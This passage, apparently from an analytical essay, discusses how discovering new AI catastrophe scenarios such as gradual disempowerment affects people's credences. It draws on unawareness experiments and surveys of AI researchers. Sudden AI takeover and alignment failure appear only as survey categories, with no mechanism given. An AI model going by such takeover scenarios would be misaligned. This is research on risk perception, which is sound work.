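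### Attitudes to risk

Researchers usually infer people's credences from their bets, but a discovery that made someone more cautious could change their bets without changing their credences. Karni and Vierø's original theory assumed that this doesn't happen, and two pairs of economists have designed tests of whether it does.

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, had participants choose repeatedly between sure amounts and a lottery, in three phases. The first and third phases were the same for everybody. In the second, a control group faced an ordinary lottery, another group faced an ambiguous one, and the remaining groups faced lotteries with outcomes they did not know about. Of these, some knew how many outcomes were missing, some knew only that outcomes were missing, and some did not know that anything was missing. Comparing each group's choices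 in the first and third phases separates a lasting change in attitude toward risk from a reaction to the second-phase lottery.

Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, used a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so that people discovered for themselves how much they had missed. The experiment ran online with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (Augusto de Araujo and Piermont 2019, *Unawareness and risk*). More exposure to unawareness did not by itself change how much risk people took. But people who had experienced more unawareness avoided risk more when the gamble was framed in terms of the puzzle than when it was framed neutrally. The control group showed no such difference.

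If this carries over, a reader unsettled by the idea of gradual disempowerment might bet more cautiously on anything to do with AI but not on a horse race. An observer who inferred credences from those bets would overestimate how pessimistic the reader had become. The estimates in the urn experiments avoid this problem because the payment scheme works for any attitude to risk.

In the urn experiment, students showed the opposite attitude. Before the new balls were introduced, those who had been warned wanted about 135 to 138 tokens to give up a draw, while the others wanted about 110. Becker and colleagues conclude that hope outweighed fear, but add that asking for a selling price tends to raise the value people put on uncertain prospects. Valuations fell once students had seen the low prize, but even that prize was worth 75 cents, so their earlier hope is weak evidence of how people react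 to a new way for civilisation to fail.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Early surveys mostly asked about AI catastrophe as a whole. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), Scott Alexander describes a survey of 550 people that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. Respondents in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent. Alexander warns that people who found the subject silly may not have replied.

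For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 answered. The survey asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide their credence among several scenarios. These included a takeover by a single superintelligence of the kind Bostrom had described, the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, misuse, and a category for anything else. Respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely.

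In a survey conducted more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment, at least 75 specialists estimated the probability of a slow loss of control, although in Christiano's version, where alignment fails. Respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had occurred, so their probabilities for the different scenarios added up to 1, and any new scenario could only take probability from the others. If someone had answered again in 2025 with gradual disempowerment on the list, their answers would still have added up to 1, even if their overall probability of catastrophe had risen.

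In the LessWrong discussion of the survey, the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were not cleanly exclusive and call the results "signposts". They also confirm that one question combined catastrophes from using AI too much with those from using it too little.

The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them about the long-run effect of machines that can outperform people at every task. Respondents assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent in 2022 and about the same in autumn 2023, when the next edition surveyed 2,778 researchers. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

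Gradual disempowerment is hard to place on this scale. A respondent who pictures people living comfortably without any say in their future might call that "extremely bad", "on balance bad" or even neutral. So someone who came to expect it could raise their total credence in catastrophe, as the running example defines it, without changing their answer for the worst outcome.

AI Impacts also asked about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which clearly includes gradual disempowerment. In 2022 the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group of respondents was asked only about cases where these outcomes result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though the narrower set of cases can't be more likely than the broader one. Since different people answered, chance may explain some of the gap,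 but one would also expect a gap if naming a cause brings it to mind, as with the split branches of the fault tree. The gap of 5 percentage points equals the entire credence that the reader in the running example gives to gradual disempowerment.

One respondent, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey speculated about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". His complaint is fair here, because a respondent who had thought only of takeover and one who had thought of every route proposed since Bostrom's could both answer 5 per cent.

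*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also notes that there are few data on which scenarios experts find plausible. Its survey found that many skilled AI researchers had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them worried least about catastrophe. This could be because learning about each new danger raises a person's estimate of the total risk, or because worried people read more about safety. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

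Later surveys haven't closed the gap. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question combines all causes, and respondents interpreted it differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel that answers repeated rounds of questions, which is the right design for tracking how people change their minds. But that round covered timelines and benchmark scores, not the routes to catastrophe.

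### What a change in the totals could mean

No one appears to have surveyed the same people before and after January 2025 about their credences in a full list of AI futures. Published totals from different years can't replace such a survey, partly because the respondents and wording differ.

Suppose 100 forecasters all start with the credences of the reader in the running example and give gradual disempowerment 0.05. Ten take that probability from sudden takeover, five from misuse or war, and 85 from "no AI catastrophe".

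| Future | Before | The 10 | The 5 | The 85 | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Misuse or war | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Gradual disempowerment | not considered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.8075 |
| Total catastrophe credence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.1925 |

The averages match proportional shrinkage exactly, though none of the forecasters shrank their credences in proportion. The numbers in each group were chosen to produce this, but the urn experiments found a milder version of it, in which the average was stable although most people changed their ratios. Surveys usually report medians, which would mislead differently here. The median total is 0.20, as if everybody had taken the credence for the new possibility from "no AI catastrophe".

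A total alone is even less informative. It would also rise from 0.15 to 0.1925 if every forecaster assigned 0.0425 to gradual disempowerment and took all of it from "no AI catastrophe". A forecaster who had never heard of gradual disempowerment could reach 0.1925 too, by becoming more worried about takeover after three years of AI news.
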